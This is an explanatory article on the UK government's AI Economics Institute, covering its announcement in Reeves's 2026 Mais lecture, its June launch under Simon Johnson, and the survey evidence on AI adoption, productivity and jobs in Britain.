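# The UK's AI Economics Institute

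## What did Reeves announce, and what was then set up?

The AI Economics Institute (AIEI) is a research body inside the British government that studies how artificial intelligence affects productivity (output per hour worked), jobs and economic growth. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced it in a lecture on 17 March 2026, and the government launched it on 8 June with the economist Simon Johnson as chair. In March, Reeves described a body that would monitor AI's effects alongside an existing team of officials. By June, ministers had made that team part of the institute and added economic modelling to its work.

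The Chancellor is the UK's finance minister and heads HM Treasury, which is responsible for taxation, public spending and economic policy. The Treasury's partner in the institute was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran policy on research, digital technology and AI. Andy Burnham's government decided to disband DSIT in July 2026.

Reeves made her announcement in the Mais lecture, an annual address at Bayes Business School in London. The Institute for Government, a think tank, described the lecture in *Four things we learned from Rachel Reeves’ Mais lecture* as a chance for chancellors, central bank governors and sometimes prime ministers to set out their thinking on the economy. Croft (2026), in *Will Rachel Reeves let history repeat itself?*, counted eight chancellors among the speakers. Reeves had already given the lecture in 2024, while in opposition,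 and according to the Institute for Government, nobody had previously given it twice.

### The four steps of the AI strategy

Most of *Mais Lecture 2026* (Reeves, 2026) covered other subjects. Reeves argued that weak productivity growth lay behind Britain's economic problems, that low investment was the main cause, and that an "active and strategic state" should respond with three big choices: growth in every region, AI and innovation, and a closer relationship with the European Union. On AI, she said a country could leave the technology to others, leave it to the market and a "super-wealthy few", or have the state shape it in the common interest. She chose the third and set out a four-step strategy.

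Reeves put computing capacity first. She wanted enough data centres in Britain to protect sensitive data, withstand shocks from abroad and support domestic use of AI. She was fairly unenthusiastic about building more than that, and said data centres were not an end in themselves.

The second step was to compete where Britain is already strong, and she named AI applications, chip design and cyber security. No country in Britain's position could own every layer of the technology, so the aim was a "sovereign edge" and not a "sovereign wall". The practical measures were mostly for companies:

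- a £500 million Sovereign AI unit to help British AI firms start and grow
- limits on the non-compete clauses that stop workers moving between firms
- a pledge to buy up to £1 billion of quantum computers from the first UK companies to make them at commercial scale
- "Growth Labs", with powers to amend regulations temporarily so that firms can test new products

Straight after discussing the Growth Labs, Reeves ended the second step by inviting anyone hoping to build a new AI product to "come to the UK". She said the government would back their experiments.

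The third was adoption, meaning the use of AI by firms and public services. Reeves repeated the government's aim to have the fastest adoption in the G7 group of large advanced economies, and promised a summit later in the year to bring technology companies together with businesses ready to use their products.

Reeves came to the institute only in the fourth step, on jobs. She began by acknowledging that people feared for their work and their children's prospects. She then listed training measures already under way, including an ambition to teach AI skills to as many as ten million workers and £27 million to help employers fill or create technology jobs. To these she added the institute as the new item.

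The invitation to entrepreneurs and the institute belong to different parts of the speech, separated by the whole passage on adoption. Reeves offered founders capital, customers and looser rules, and she offered the institute to workers who were worried about what AI would do to them. The Press Association's story, *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026), blurred this distinction by joining the two in its headline. Its opening sentence also put the invitation after the announcement of the institute, reversing the order in the published text. A reader could easily mistake the institute for a support scheme for start-ups. Nor did the government use the institute to sell the strategy to business. Its press release *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, issued before the lecture to promote a £2.5 billion package for AI and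 quantum technology, did not mention the institute.

### What the March announcement contained

Reeves announced the institute in three sentences. She said the government was setting it up "building on the example of the AI Security Institute", the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Markson (2026), in *Fiscal devolution, AI and closer ties with the EU*, dates that body to 2023. The new institute would use leading experts to monitor closely how AI was affecting productivity and labour markets, and would help ministers act "swiftly and appropriately" so that working people came out of the transition better off.

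In a written statement to Parliament the same day, recorded in Hansard as *Mais Speech* (2026), Reeves added only that the institute would "work with the future of work unit", a team in DSIT. *Chancellor’s growth plan sets key principles for UK-EU alignment*, a UK government news story also published that day, used nearly the same words in its single bullet point on the institute.

Reeves left a good deal open:

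- the budget
- who would lead the institute
- when it would start work
- its legal form, and which ministry would be responsible for it

Reeves said in her statement in Hansard that existing departmental budgets would cover everything in the lecture except the new city investment funds and some extra finance for the Oxford–Cambridge area. The institute would therefore get no new money in the current spending period, and she did not say how much of the existing money it would get. She did give figures that afternoon for several other items, from the Sovereign AI unit to land purchases around Cambridge, so ministers had most likely settled on the idea of an institute before they had worked out its design.

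### The unit that already existed

The AI and the Future of Work Unit (the Future of Work Unit) was less than two months old when Reeves spoke, but the idea was older. *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026), by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, traces it to the Pissarides Review, a three-year research programme led by the economist Christopher Pissarides. The review's final report, in January 2025, recommended a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government and a minister to go with it. IFOW hosted the review and has an interest in claiming the credit, but there was at least a personal link, because Abby Gilbert, the review's former programme director, joined the unit's expert panel.

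Liz Kendall, then the Secretary of State in charge of DSIT, announced the unit on 28 January 2026. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, said that some jobs would go and others would take their place. She said the unit would analyse AI's effect on the labour market and bring together practical help for workers from across government, including the ministries for work, education and business and the Treasury. The CBI, which represents employers, and the TUC, the federation of trade unions, agreed to join the panel guiding it. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reported that the unit would also advise on when the government should introduce new policies.

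On the day of Kendall's speech, the government published a review of existing research, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). Its main message was that little was known about AI's effect on jobs. For example, several studies had found hiring falling faster in occupations whose tasks AI could in principle do, but none had shown that AI was the cause. The review also set out a plan for the unit, whose staff would develop and track six groups of indicators, covering AI's capabilities, its spread among businesses, changes within jobs, differences between groups of people and places, the wider economy, and the creation of new jobs. They intended to publish updates, subject to agreement across government.

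The unit then formed a partnership with LinkedIn to study hiring. The first result, the UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), came out on 8 June, the day the institute launched. Hiring on LinkedIn in the UK was 14% lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, and entry-level hiring had fallen roughly in line with the rest. Of 38 entry-level occupations with enough data, 30 were shrinking. Hiring fell 27% for junior software engineers and rose 25% for retail assistants. The unit's analysts judged the pattern consistent with an effect of AI but would not call it evidence that AI was responsible. That seems right, since the weakest occupations were also ones where employers already had plenty of applicants.

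### The launch in June

The government launched the institute on Monday 8 June at the Science Museum in London, during the AI Adoption Summit that Reeves had promised in March. The government's website gives 9 June as the publication date of Reeves's speech, but *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026) is dated 8 June. Reeves also mentioned that the Prime Minister had spoken "this morning", and Starmer gave his speech, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026), on 8 June.

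In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves said she had first set out the institute in the Mais lecture. She called it a joint research organisation of the Treasury and DSIT, and announced that Johnson, a Nobel laureate, had agreed to chair it. Kendall heads DSIT, but the published text of her speech that day does not mention the institute. She did announce a national prize for AI adoption that benefits workers, also with Johnson as chair, and an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of unions and employers to examine how entry-level work is changing. Both relate to the institute's subject, but she presented them as separate initiatives.

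The details are in two policy papers dated 8 June. The first, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), answered some of the questions left over from March. Ministers wanted to copy the AI Security Institute's model of a specialist team within government that can attract outside talent and has enough autonomy to move quickly. At the new institute, civil servants would work with researchers and economists hired from outside. A director and a chief economist would support Johnson, though the paper names neither, and details of an advisory board would follow.

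The institute now incorporated the Future of Work Unit rather than working with it, and took on the unit's work programme and the LinkedIn partnership. This avoided having two government teams study the same thing. But Kendall had asked the unit to coordinate practical help across ministries as well as to do research, and the UK government described the institute as "not a policy-setting body". The institute would keep up the unit's contacts with unions and businesses, but neither June paper explains who would take over the coordination.

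The second paper, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), is a prospectus for the research. It gives the institute two functions: to build and analyse evidence on AI's economic effects in the UK, and to develop models and scenarios that link AI's possible paths to economy-wide outcomes. This goes well beyond the monitoring of productivity and labour markets that Reeves had described in March. The prospectus also covers competition between firms, trade, and how income is divided between workers and owners of capital.

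At the launch, a group of businesses signed the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), a voluntary pledge to share aggregated data on how they use AI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed a joint statement with the government on working with the institute, and the government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. The institute is easy to confuse with Microsoft's own AI Economy Institute, a research programme that supports academics in several countries and uses the same initials, as Microsoft's *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!* shows.

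It is hard to judge how far the institute existed on launch day. In the launch paper, the UK government wrote that it "has established" the institute and gave a DSIT e-mail address for people who wanted to work there. In the LinkedIn brief, published the same day, the government wrote that the institute "is being established", which looks closer to the truth. The institute had a chair, a research plan and a small team inherited from DSIT, but the government gave no budget in either policy paper, and the term "joint research organisation" leaves it unclear whether the institute is legally separate from the ministries that founded it.

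| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Reeves announces the institute in the Mais lecture and tells Parliament that it will work with the Future of Work Unit |
| 8 June | The government publishes the two policy papers and merges the unit into the institute; Reeves names Johnson as chair at the AI Adoption Summit |
| 9 June | The government publishes the text of Reeves's summit speech |
| 30 June | Deadline the government set itself for starting the working group with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft |

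## What part was the institute meant to play in growth policy?

The institute was a small part of a wider argument about why Britain has grown so slowly. In the Mais lecture, Reeves said that productivity growth had slowed more sharply in the UK since the 2008 financial crisis than in any other G7 economy. Investment gives workers better tools and puts new ideas to use, but she said the UK had been at the bottom of the G7 for public and private investment combined for most of the past thirty years.

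The UK's growth has slowed. In *Growth Mais-day*, a response for the Resolution Foundation, a living-standards think tank, Hale (2026) reported that GDP per person had risen 0.8% since its pre-pandemic peak. At the earlier trend, that growth would have taken about seven months instead of six years. More recent figures are better. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published in October, reports productivity growth above 2% for the previous year and a 7.5% rise in business investment since the start of the Parliament in 2024. But one good year makes up for little of a slowdown that began in 2008.

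Reeves blamed a doctrine of leaving markets to themselves, and her remedy was the "active and strategic state". Such a state, as she described it, picks out industries where Britain might have an advantage, takes on some of the risk of investing in them, and changes rules that get in the way. It needs to know more about a technology than a state that leaves the technology to the market. The UK government made this connection in the institute's prospectus, where it promised an "active and strategic role in understanding and responding to AI’s economic impacts".

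AI was one of Reeves's three big choices because she thought it could raise productivity across the economy and speed up invention. At the AI Adoption Summit in June, she said the biggest gains lay in adoption, and cited an OECD estimate of their size. She set out measures against three barriers: poor access to data, uncertainty about regulation, and difficulty commercialising the technology. She mentioned the institute only after this, when she turned to managing the transition.

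The institute's job was to help the government see who was gaining and losing from AI adoption, not to speed adoption up. The institute has one bullet point in the UK government's announcement of its June adoption package. Other bullet points cover adoption plans for particular industries and £5 million for each AI Growth Zone to help local businesses use AI and train local workers.

### How could anyone tell which country is fastest?

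The strategy's headline target, the fastest AI adoption in the G7, is vague. Reeves gave no measure or date for it in March or June. She could have meant that the UK would have the largest share of firms using AI, or that its share would rise most quickly. A country that starts far behind can have the fastest-rising share for years without having the largest.

AI adoption can also look widespread or barely begun, depending on how use is measured. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the UK, the US, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity at their own firm over the past three years, so a country could have the highest share of firms using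 AI and still see little growth from it.

The survey covers only three of the G7 countries, leaving out Canada, France, Italy and Japan. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports a later and even narrower survey by Intuit, which sells accounting software to small businesses. In it, 88% of small British firms used AI regularly, up from 68% in October 2025, and they had overtaken American firms for the first time. Intuit has an interest in the subject, and its respondents may be keener on software than most. The speed of the rise also suggests that this measure will soon stop being useful for comparing countries, because nearly every firm will use AI.

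Depth of use would be a better test. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers whether firms use AI, what percentage of their staff use it and how often, and how much firms spend on it. But it surveys only British businesses, so it cannot be used to rank the UK against other countries. That would require asking similar samples of firms in all seven countries the same questions.

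In August the UK government announced that John Healey, by then Chancellor, planned to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries. Common survey questions would be an obvious first project. For now, British small firms seem to be doing well against American ones, but these surveys can't show whether the UK ranks first or fifth in the G7.

### Evidence without the power to decide

In both June papers, the UK government said the institute would not set policy. Departments are responsible for decisions about AI, and the government said they are already making them. The institute is meant to improve the quality and timeliness of the evidence behind those decisions. It cannot start a training scheme or change a benefit, and the papers do not oblige departments to consult it before acting or to respond to its findings.

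Ministers also influence the institute. In its prospectus, the UK government says it wants "live policy questions" to shape the research, and that these will come from its own priorities. This is sensible for a small team, because ministers are more likely to read an answer to a question they asked. But a government promoting AI may be slow to ask awkward questions about it, and the public may not see all the answers, since the government promised to publish only "selected analysis".

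The prospectus proposes several ways to give officials evidence. Staff would collect regular indicators and put them on dashboards for use across government. They would also study firms and workers using AI, commission outside research, and build detailed scenarios of possible futures to test policies against.

### From a hiring figure to a decision

Neither June paper describes the whole route from a finding to a policy, but the functions they list indicate how it might go. Suppose that entry-level hiring fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI could in principle do or speed up a large share of the tasks. This is realistic, given what the Future of Work Unit had already found for junior software engineers. *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (Wong, 2026) quotes the institute's chair as describing early-career white-collar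 workers as "in the line of fire".

The fall in hiring would show up first on the dashboards. Analysts would check that it was more than a temporary fluctuation and break it down by occupation, region and age. Officials could not do much with the figure alone, because hiring falls for many reasons.

The institute's researchers would then look for the cause, since an occupation exposed to AI can shrink for unrelated reasons, such as high interest rates or overhiring a few years earlier. They might compare firms that had brought in AI with similar firms that had not, to see whether the first group had cut junior hiring more. That comparison requires data on which firms use AI, which is why the UK government wants the institute to collect evidence on how firms actually use it, and not just measure exposure.

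Next, the modellers would ask how long the fall might last. In one scenario, firms pause recruitment while they work out what AI can do, and then start hiring again. In another, AI takes over junior tasks permanently, and firms train too few people to fill senior jobs later. For each scenario, the institute could estimate how many people would be out of work and how that would affect tax receipts and benefit spending.

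At this point the institute would hand over to the departments, which already have a number of levers:

- **Training.** Cogent Skills' *UK Budget November 2025*, a summary for science employers, lists £725 million for the Growth and Skills Levy. The reformed levy fully funds apprenticeships for under-25s at small and medium-sized firms, and introduces short courses in subjects including AI.
- **Benefits and job placements.** The same Budget put £820 million into a Youth Guarantee. This offers a six-month paid placement to eligible 18- to 21-year-olds who have been on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for 18 months. The government pays all the wages for 25 hours a week.
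- **Tax.** The Treasury could cut the payroll taxes that employers pay on young recruits, or leave them alone and spend the money elsewhere.

The right choice depends heavily on what caused the fall. If it was a weak economy, a wage subsidy or a tax cut could support young people until hiring recovered. If AI had taken over the work, the same subsidy would pay for experience in jobs that were disappearing, and redesigning apprenticeships around the remaining tasks would make more sense.

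Departments would also need to know who was losing out, because one that saw only the headline fall in hiring could easily expand the wrong programme. On its November 2025 terms, for example, the Youth Guarantee would do almost nothing for a graduate who could not find a junior software job. Most people graduate at 21 or later, and would be too old for the scheme long before they had spent the required 18 months on Universal Credit.

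Once ministers had acted, the same indicators would help show whether hiring had recovered. The weakest link is probably between the institute's findings and the departments, because training, benefits and tax are split between ministries and it was still unclear who would coordinate them.

### The case for having such a body

The main argument for the institute is that AI may change the economy faster than economists can study it. Five weeks after the launch, a large group of economists said so in a short public statement, announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by 13 July. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the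 count at nearly 2,000. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) includes most of the statement's four sentences. The signatories wrote that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They called for deeper research and for leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

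In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, Korinek argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Reeves had made a very similar point in March, when she said that leadership did not mean waiting for perfect certainty. If they are right, there is a good case for monitoring AI's economic effects before they are large, because an institute founded after a wave of redundancies would have no earlier figures for comparison.

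The statement is good evidence that economists are worried and think they know too little. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, took it as an admission that the profession was working without the information it needed. The statement is much weaker evidence that the transformation will come, since the signatories wrote only that it "may" or "could".

BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), a Reuters report, names Johnson among the signatories, along with senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the call is not an outside endorsement of the British institute either. The signatories also wanted more than Britain had set up. The institute can do the research they asked for, but ministers would have to provide the incentives and guardrails.

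None of this shows that the research has to happen inside government. Universities already study the economics of AI, and the UK government said the institute should avoid work that others could do as well or better. The argument for an inside team is mostly practical, because its staff can find out what ministers are about to decide and time their work to fit, while academics may produce a better study but finish it two years after the decision.

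### Criticism of the plan and of the institute

Most of the criticism was about the wider plan. This is not surprising, given how little Reeves had said about the institute.

Wilkes came closest to attacking the AI Economics Institute, though he did not name it, in *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic*, a comment for the Institute for Government. He thought Reeves had a perfectly serviceable growth strategy but that delivering it was the problem. He wrote that Labour had at times been too fond of solving problems with new institutions, and that "setting up an institute, council or fund for X" does not make X happen. This is a fair criticism of the AI strategy but a weaker one of the institute itself, whose task is to produce evidence. The danger with the institute is that ministers might treat founding it as a policy on jobs.

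Wilkes also called it unrealistic to promise that every part of the AI strategy would aim to give people a share in the gains. He asked readers to imagine a Labour politician of the early 2000s promising the same about the internet. He argued that governments will slow innovation if they try to shield people from all its effects. Reeves did not answer him directly, but in June she repeated that an active state could ensure the gains were shared broadly. The institute could eventually help settle this disagreement by showing how much people lose from AI and whether those people can recover without help.

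The Resolution Foundation complained about investment and diffusion, the spread of technology from leading firms to the rest. Hale noted that Reeves had blamed low investment for weak growth but then said little new about private investment, with tax policy "noticeably absent". Hale wanted new technology to reach firms of middling productivity, and pointed out that British business investment in software had recently grown at half the American rate. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues supports the concern about diffusion, since AI use was higher in firms that were already more productive. The closest the government came to a reply was the set of industry adoption plans published in June, which Reeves described as practical guides for businesses of all sizes.

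Hale addressed the institute's function in a single sentence, welcoming the commitment to monitor AI's effect on labour markets. She added that policy would have to adapt if unemployment rose as much as some people fear.

Diane Coyle raised a more basic objection in December. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), she argued that almost all economic studies of AI look at how it could raise productivity, and few ask what the extra productivity will be for. In her view, growth depends on meeting people's needs and wants. Coyle was writing about the field in general, but her point also applies to the institute's prospectus, in which the government mentions new products and "demand responses" but most of the priority questions concern firms, workers and how the gains are divided.

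On the left, jobs were the main worry. *Reeves banks on AI despite jobs fears*, in the Morning Star, a newspaper close to the labour movement, appeared before the lecture and so covered only the wider plan. In the article, Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, denied that AI would destroy jobs on a huge scale and cited the industrial revolution as a precedent. That reply is fairly weak, because the economists behind the July statement expect the change to come much faster this time. The TUC had chosen to join the Future of Work Unit's panel.

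Business groups mostly wanted adoption to go further. Several contributors to the British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower*, an essay collection published in November 2026, disagree with how the government frames the problem. Nisreen Ameen, a professor at the University of Reading, called her chapter "Britain’s AI problem is not adoption. It is capability". Jason Mashinchi, who runs a technology company, called adoption an operations problem, not a technology problem. The contributors were giving their own views on the plan as a whole.

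Two organisations with a stake in the institute commented on it by name, both favourably. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, said in *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* that it had shown its support by signing the agreement to share data on AI use. It also promised to work with other business groups to hold the government to account on adoption. The Institute for the Future of Work, which had campaigned for a unit of this kind, welcomed the plans in its *June Newsletter* (2026). It also cited a recent Office for National Statistics finding that not knowing what AI can be used for remains a key barrier to adoption. If so, some of the AI Economics Institute's research could speed up adoption by showing firms what others like them are doing with AI.

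## What is the institute asked to find out, and what is already known?

The UK government gave the institute eight questions to answer from data, and most of them are still open. British firms have taken up AI quickly since 2023, but most use it lightly, and few report any effect on their productivity or staff numbers. Junior hiring has weakened in some occupations whose tasks AI can do, but nobody has shown how much of this is due to AI. Economists know least about who is getting the gains from AI.

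The UK government worded the questions for economists in the institute's prospectus. In plainer terms, they are:

1. Which firms, industries and regions are using AI, how deeply, and why are some faster than others?
2. How much does AI raise productivity, and by what means?
3. Why do some firms and industries get more out of AI than others, and how widely do the gains spread?
4. How does AI change people's tasks, their pay and their movement between jobs?
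5. Which workers does AI help or harm, and when is it "pro-worker", meaning that it makes people's skills more valuable or creates new tasks for them?
6. How much of the income from AI goes to workers and how much to owners of capital, and what does that mean for households?
7. Is AI changing which firms enter, survive and dominate their markets, and who makes the profits?
8. How does AI affect Britain's trade and its ability to compete abroad?

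Question 1 is about adoption, 2 and 3 are about productivity, 4 and 5 are about workers, and 6 to 8 are about how the gains are divided. The prospectus has a separate list of questions about the future for the institute's modellers.

### From exposed tasks to changed jobs

Most estimates of AI's economic impact start from exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could help with. The government accepts in the prospectus that these estimates are useful for finding where the economy may change most.

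But several things have to happen before exposure changes anyone's job. An employer has to adopt AI for the exposed tasks. Adoption then has to raise output per hour, which it may not do at first, because staff need to learn the tools and managers to reorganise work around them. Finally, workers and capital move between tasks, firms and industries, which economists call reallocation.

Take accounts clerks as a made-up example. Suppose they spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI could help with, and that AI halves the time these take. A set of accounts that used to need ten hours now needs seven, so productivity rises by 43%. What happens to jobs depends on how much more accounting customers buy once it is cheaper:

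| Change in accounts sold | Change in clerks' hours |
|---|---|
| None | 30% fewer |
| 20% more | 16% fewer |
| 43% more | No change |
| 60% more | 12% more |

Every row has 60% exposure and assumes that every employer adopts AI. If only a third adopt it and the rest carry on as before, the 30% fall in the top row becomes a 10% fall across the occupation. A job with high exposure could therefore change a lot, but the number of people doing it won't necessarily fall.

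Reallocation also affects how much the country gains. If the clerks who leave find equally productive work elsewhere, the economy gets the same accounts plus whatever they now produce. If they spend a year unemployed or take a job that makes little use of their skills, the national gain is smaller than the gain at the firm that adopted AI.

### How many firms use AI, and how deeply?

The best regular evidence on AI adoption comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which published *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* in July 2026. Among firms with at least ten employees, the share using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The ONS reports that 38,637 firms responded, at a response rate of 26.7%, but 38,637 is probably the number it approached, which would mean about 10,300 replies. The survey covers business conditions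 in general, so AI users have no obvious reason to reply more often than other firms. It leaves out finance.

The depth of use has changed much less. The average AI-using firm used 1.4 AI technologies in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. The ONS admits that this measure is crude, because a firm that runs everything through one language model counts as using one technology. In June it therefore asked firms how much they used AI, and only 10% of the users said "extensively", which is between 3% and 4% of all firms of this size.

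AI use also varies by industry, from 58% of firms in information and communication to 13% in construction. Among large firms, 49% use AI, compared with 28% of very small ones. But among firms that use AI, 17% of the smallest reported extensive use, compared with 9% of the largest. This may be because one keen person can make up much of the workforce in a tiny firm, and because large firms were more often unsure of the answer.

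The government's survey shows a similarly fast rise. Interviewers for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025, and found that 16% used AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade ran a second wave of 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share had doubled to 32%, and that real estate had the second-highest rate of any industry, at 45%.

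Other surveys give higher figures. The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) found that 54% of firms used AI, up from 35% a year earlier, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). In the UK government's *UK business data survey 2026*, 41% of firms that handle digitised data used AI. Since 86% of firms handle such data, that is about 35% of all firms if the others use no AI. The survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues gives the highest figure.

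| Source | When | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | February–May 2025 | Private firms with 5 or more employees | 16% |
| Ingham, on the government's second wave | January–April 2026 | A representative sample of UK firms | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Firms with 10 or more employees | 35% |
| UK government | 2025–26 | Firms that handle digitised data | 41% |
| IT Brief UK, on the BCC survey | Published March 2026 | Mostly small and medium-sized firms | 54% |
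| Yotzov and colleagues | Published early 2026 | Senior executives at UK firms | 71% |

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from differences in who answers the survey and what counts as use. The ONS thinks senior executives take a broad view of whether their firm uses any AI, while lower estimates come from questions about particular uses. Employers may also not know how much their staff use AI. In ONS surveys from May and June 2026, 55% of working people said they used AI for work or education, well above the share of firms that reported using it. The estimated levels are therefore unreliable, but all three surveys that have been run more than once found a steep rise.

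The ONS also cites an international comparison relevant to the government's target of the fastest AI adoption in the G7. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that in early 2026 about 36% of British workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 43% of American workers and lower shares in France, Germany and Italy. Britain ranked second among these five G7 countries, but the comparison covers current levels of use, not how fast they are rising.

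It is less clear why some firms go further than others. Firms most often mention a lack of expertise as a barrier to adoption, and firms in every size group mention cost, but 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barrier. Earlier ONS work found that better-managed firms were more likely to adopt AI. Good management may help firms adopt it, or successful firms may be more likely both to be well managed and to use AI.

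The institute has little reason to run another adoption survey, because the ONS and the business department already have one each and university economists have worked on the BCC's. It could add more by using AI suppliers' records to find out what people use AI for at work. Academics can ask for those records too, but the government has already agreed to work with four of the main suppliers.

### Does AI make firms more productive?

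In DSIT's 2025 survey, 56% of firms that use AI said their employees had become more productive since they adopted it, 35% saw no change and 1% saw a fall. Only 12% reported an increase in revenue, while 77% reported no change.

These answers depend on how the question is worded. When DSIT asked the same firms about the effects AI had had on them, 75% reported better workforce productivity. That is 19 percentage points more than when it asked directly about a change in productivity, though the two questions cover nearly the same thing. DSIT also warned that the figures were self-reported and might not be accurate.

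DSIT asked only AI users about productivity. They were 16% of firms, so only about 9% of all firms reported a gain. That is close to the one in ten executives who reported an effect in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, although the two results seem to conflict. The match is partly a coincidence, because most of the executives' firms did use AI. Executives seem to have been less ready to report a gain than the people in charge of technology, whom DSIT interviewed.

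American evidence suggests that managers do overestimate the gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical US firms and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind those the executives perceived. Other explanations are possible. An employee who drafts a report in half the time may spend the rest improving it, and better reports do not necessarily raise sales.

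The same survey found that gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. British firms seem to be using AI differently. In the ONS survey, nearly 60% of businesses said they used AI to improve their operations, and far fewer used it to develop products or enter new markets. If firms are mostly doing the same work more cheaply, that may explain why revenue has barely moved.

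AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the recent improvement in national productivity growth, unless its effects grew very suddenly in 2026. As a rough calculation, suppose one firm in ten benefits from AI, and those firms employ a tenth of the workforce. They would need to become about 10% more productive in a year to add one percentage point to national productivity growth. The required gain may be somewhat smaller because large firms use AI more.

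Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the US central bank, reached a similar view of America in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They reviewed evidence up to about June and judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. US productivity growth has picked up, but they thought most of the improvement came before generative AI could have caused it. More American than British workers use AI, so if the effect is hard to find there, it will probably be hard to find in Britain too.

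The effect could still grow. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. The surveys are also slow to pick up change. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the previous three years, and for much of that time AI was weaker than it is now and fewer firms used it.

There is still no good estimate of how much AI has changed output per hour at British firms, or good explanation of why it has worked better at some of them. University economists could provide both. They often compare firms before and after a change, and they can apply to use many official business records. Unlike a university, the government decides who gets help from its programmes, so it can run experiments with them. It is already paying for help with AI for local businesses in the AI Growth Zones. If more firms apply than there are places, officials could choose among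 them by lottery, and the institute could then compare the firms that got help with those that did not.

### Have firms cut jobs?

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the ONS survey, about half said it had made no difference, and many others were unsure or thought the question did not apply. Cuts were most common among medium-sized firms, of which just under 7% reported any. Among firms using AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change in headcount, 6% a fall and 1% a rise. The ONS did not ask how large these changes were.

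The BCC survey found even less change. According to IT Brief UK, 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% said job roles were unchanged.

That average hides larger changes at a small group of firms. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, separated firms using general tools such as ChatGPT from the one in ten with AI built for their own needs. About a fifth of the firms with bespoke systems reported staff cuts because of AI, and these firms were roughly three times as likely to have restructured jobs. The firms reporting such cuts were only about 2% of all those surveyed, but if bespoke systems spread, present averages will be a poor guide to what follows. Firms already planning to reorganise may also have been the ones that paid for such systems, in which case the results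 may reflect those plans as well as the effect of AI.

Yotzov and colleagues also found little effect on jobs. Nine in ten executives reported no effect over the past three years. Executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms slightly over the next three years, while employees expected a small increase.

All these surveys could miss the most likely early effect, a fall in hiring. Managers who stop recruiting graduates may not think of this as a job cut, because they haven't dismissed anyone. Clare Lombardelli, who helps set interest rates at the Bank of England, said in November that the jobs market was cooling because of weak hiring rather than firing, according to Financial News' *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (2026). She said young people made up about 40% of the unemployed. If AI is reducing employment, the effect would probably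 show up in vacancies first.

The LinkedIn figures the government published in June fit this in part, because hiring fell for junior software engineers while it rose for retail assistants. But Koopman (2026) reported in *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* that LinkedIn's UK head did not think AI was the main cause. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, sells AI, so this opinion is not disinterested. Koopman also reported that hiring had fallen faster in London than in any other major British city. That would fit an effect of AI, since DSIT's 2025 survey found that London firms were more likely than average to use it. But London also has many finance and technology employers, whose hiring rises and falls for other reasons.

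In America, Carollo and colleagues judged AI's effects on jobs to be small and somewhat mixed. They saw evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and thought most of the transition was still to come. This is a slightly stronger conclusion than any the British government has drawn.

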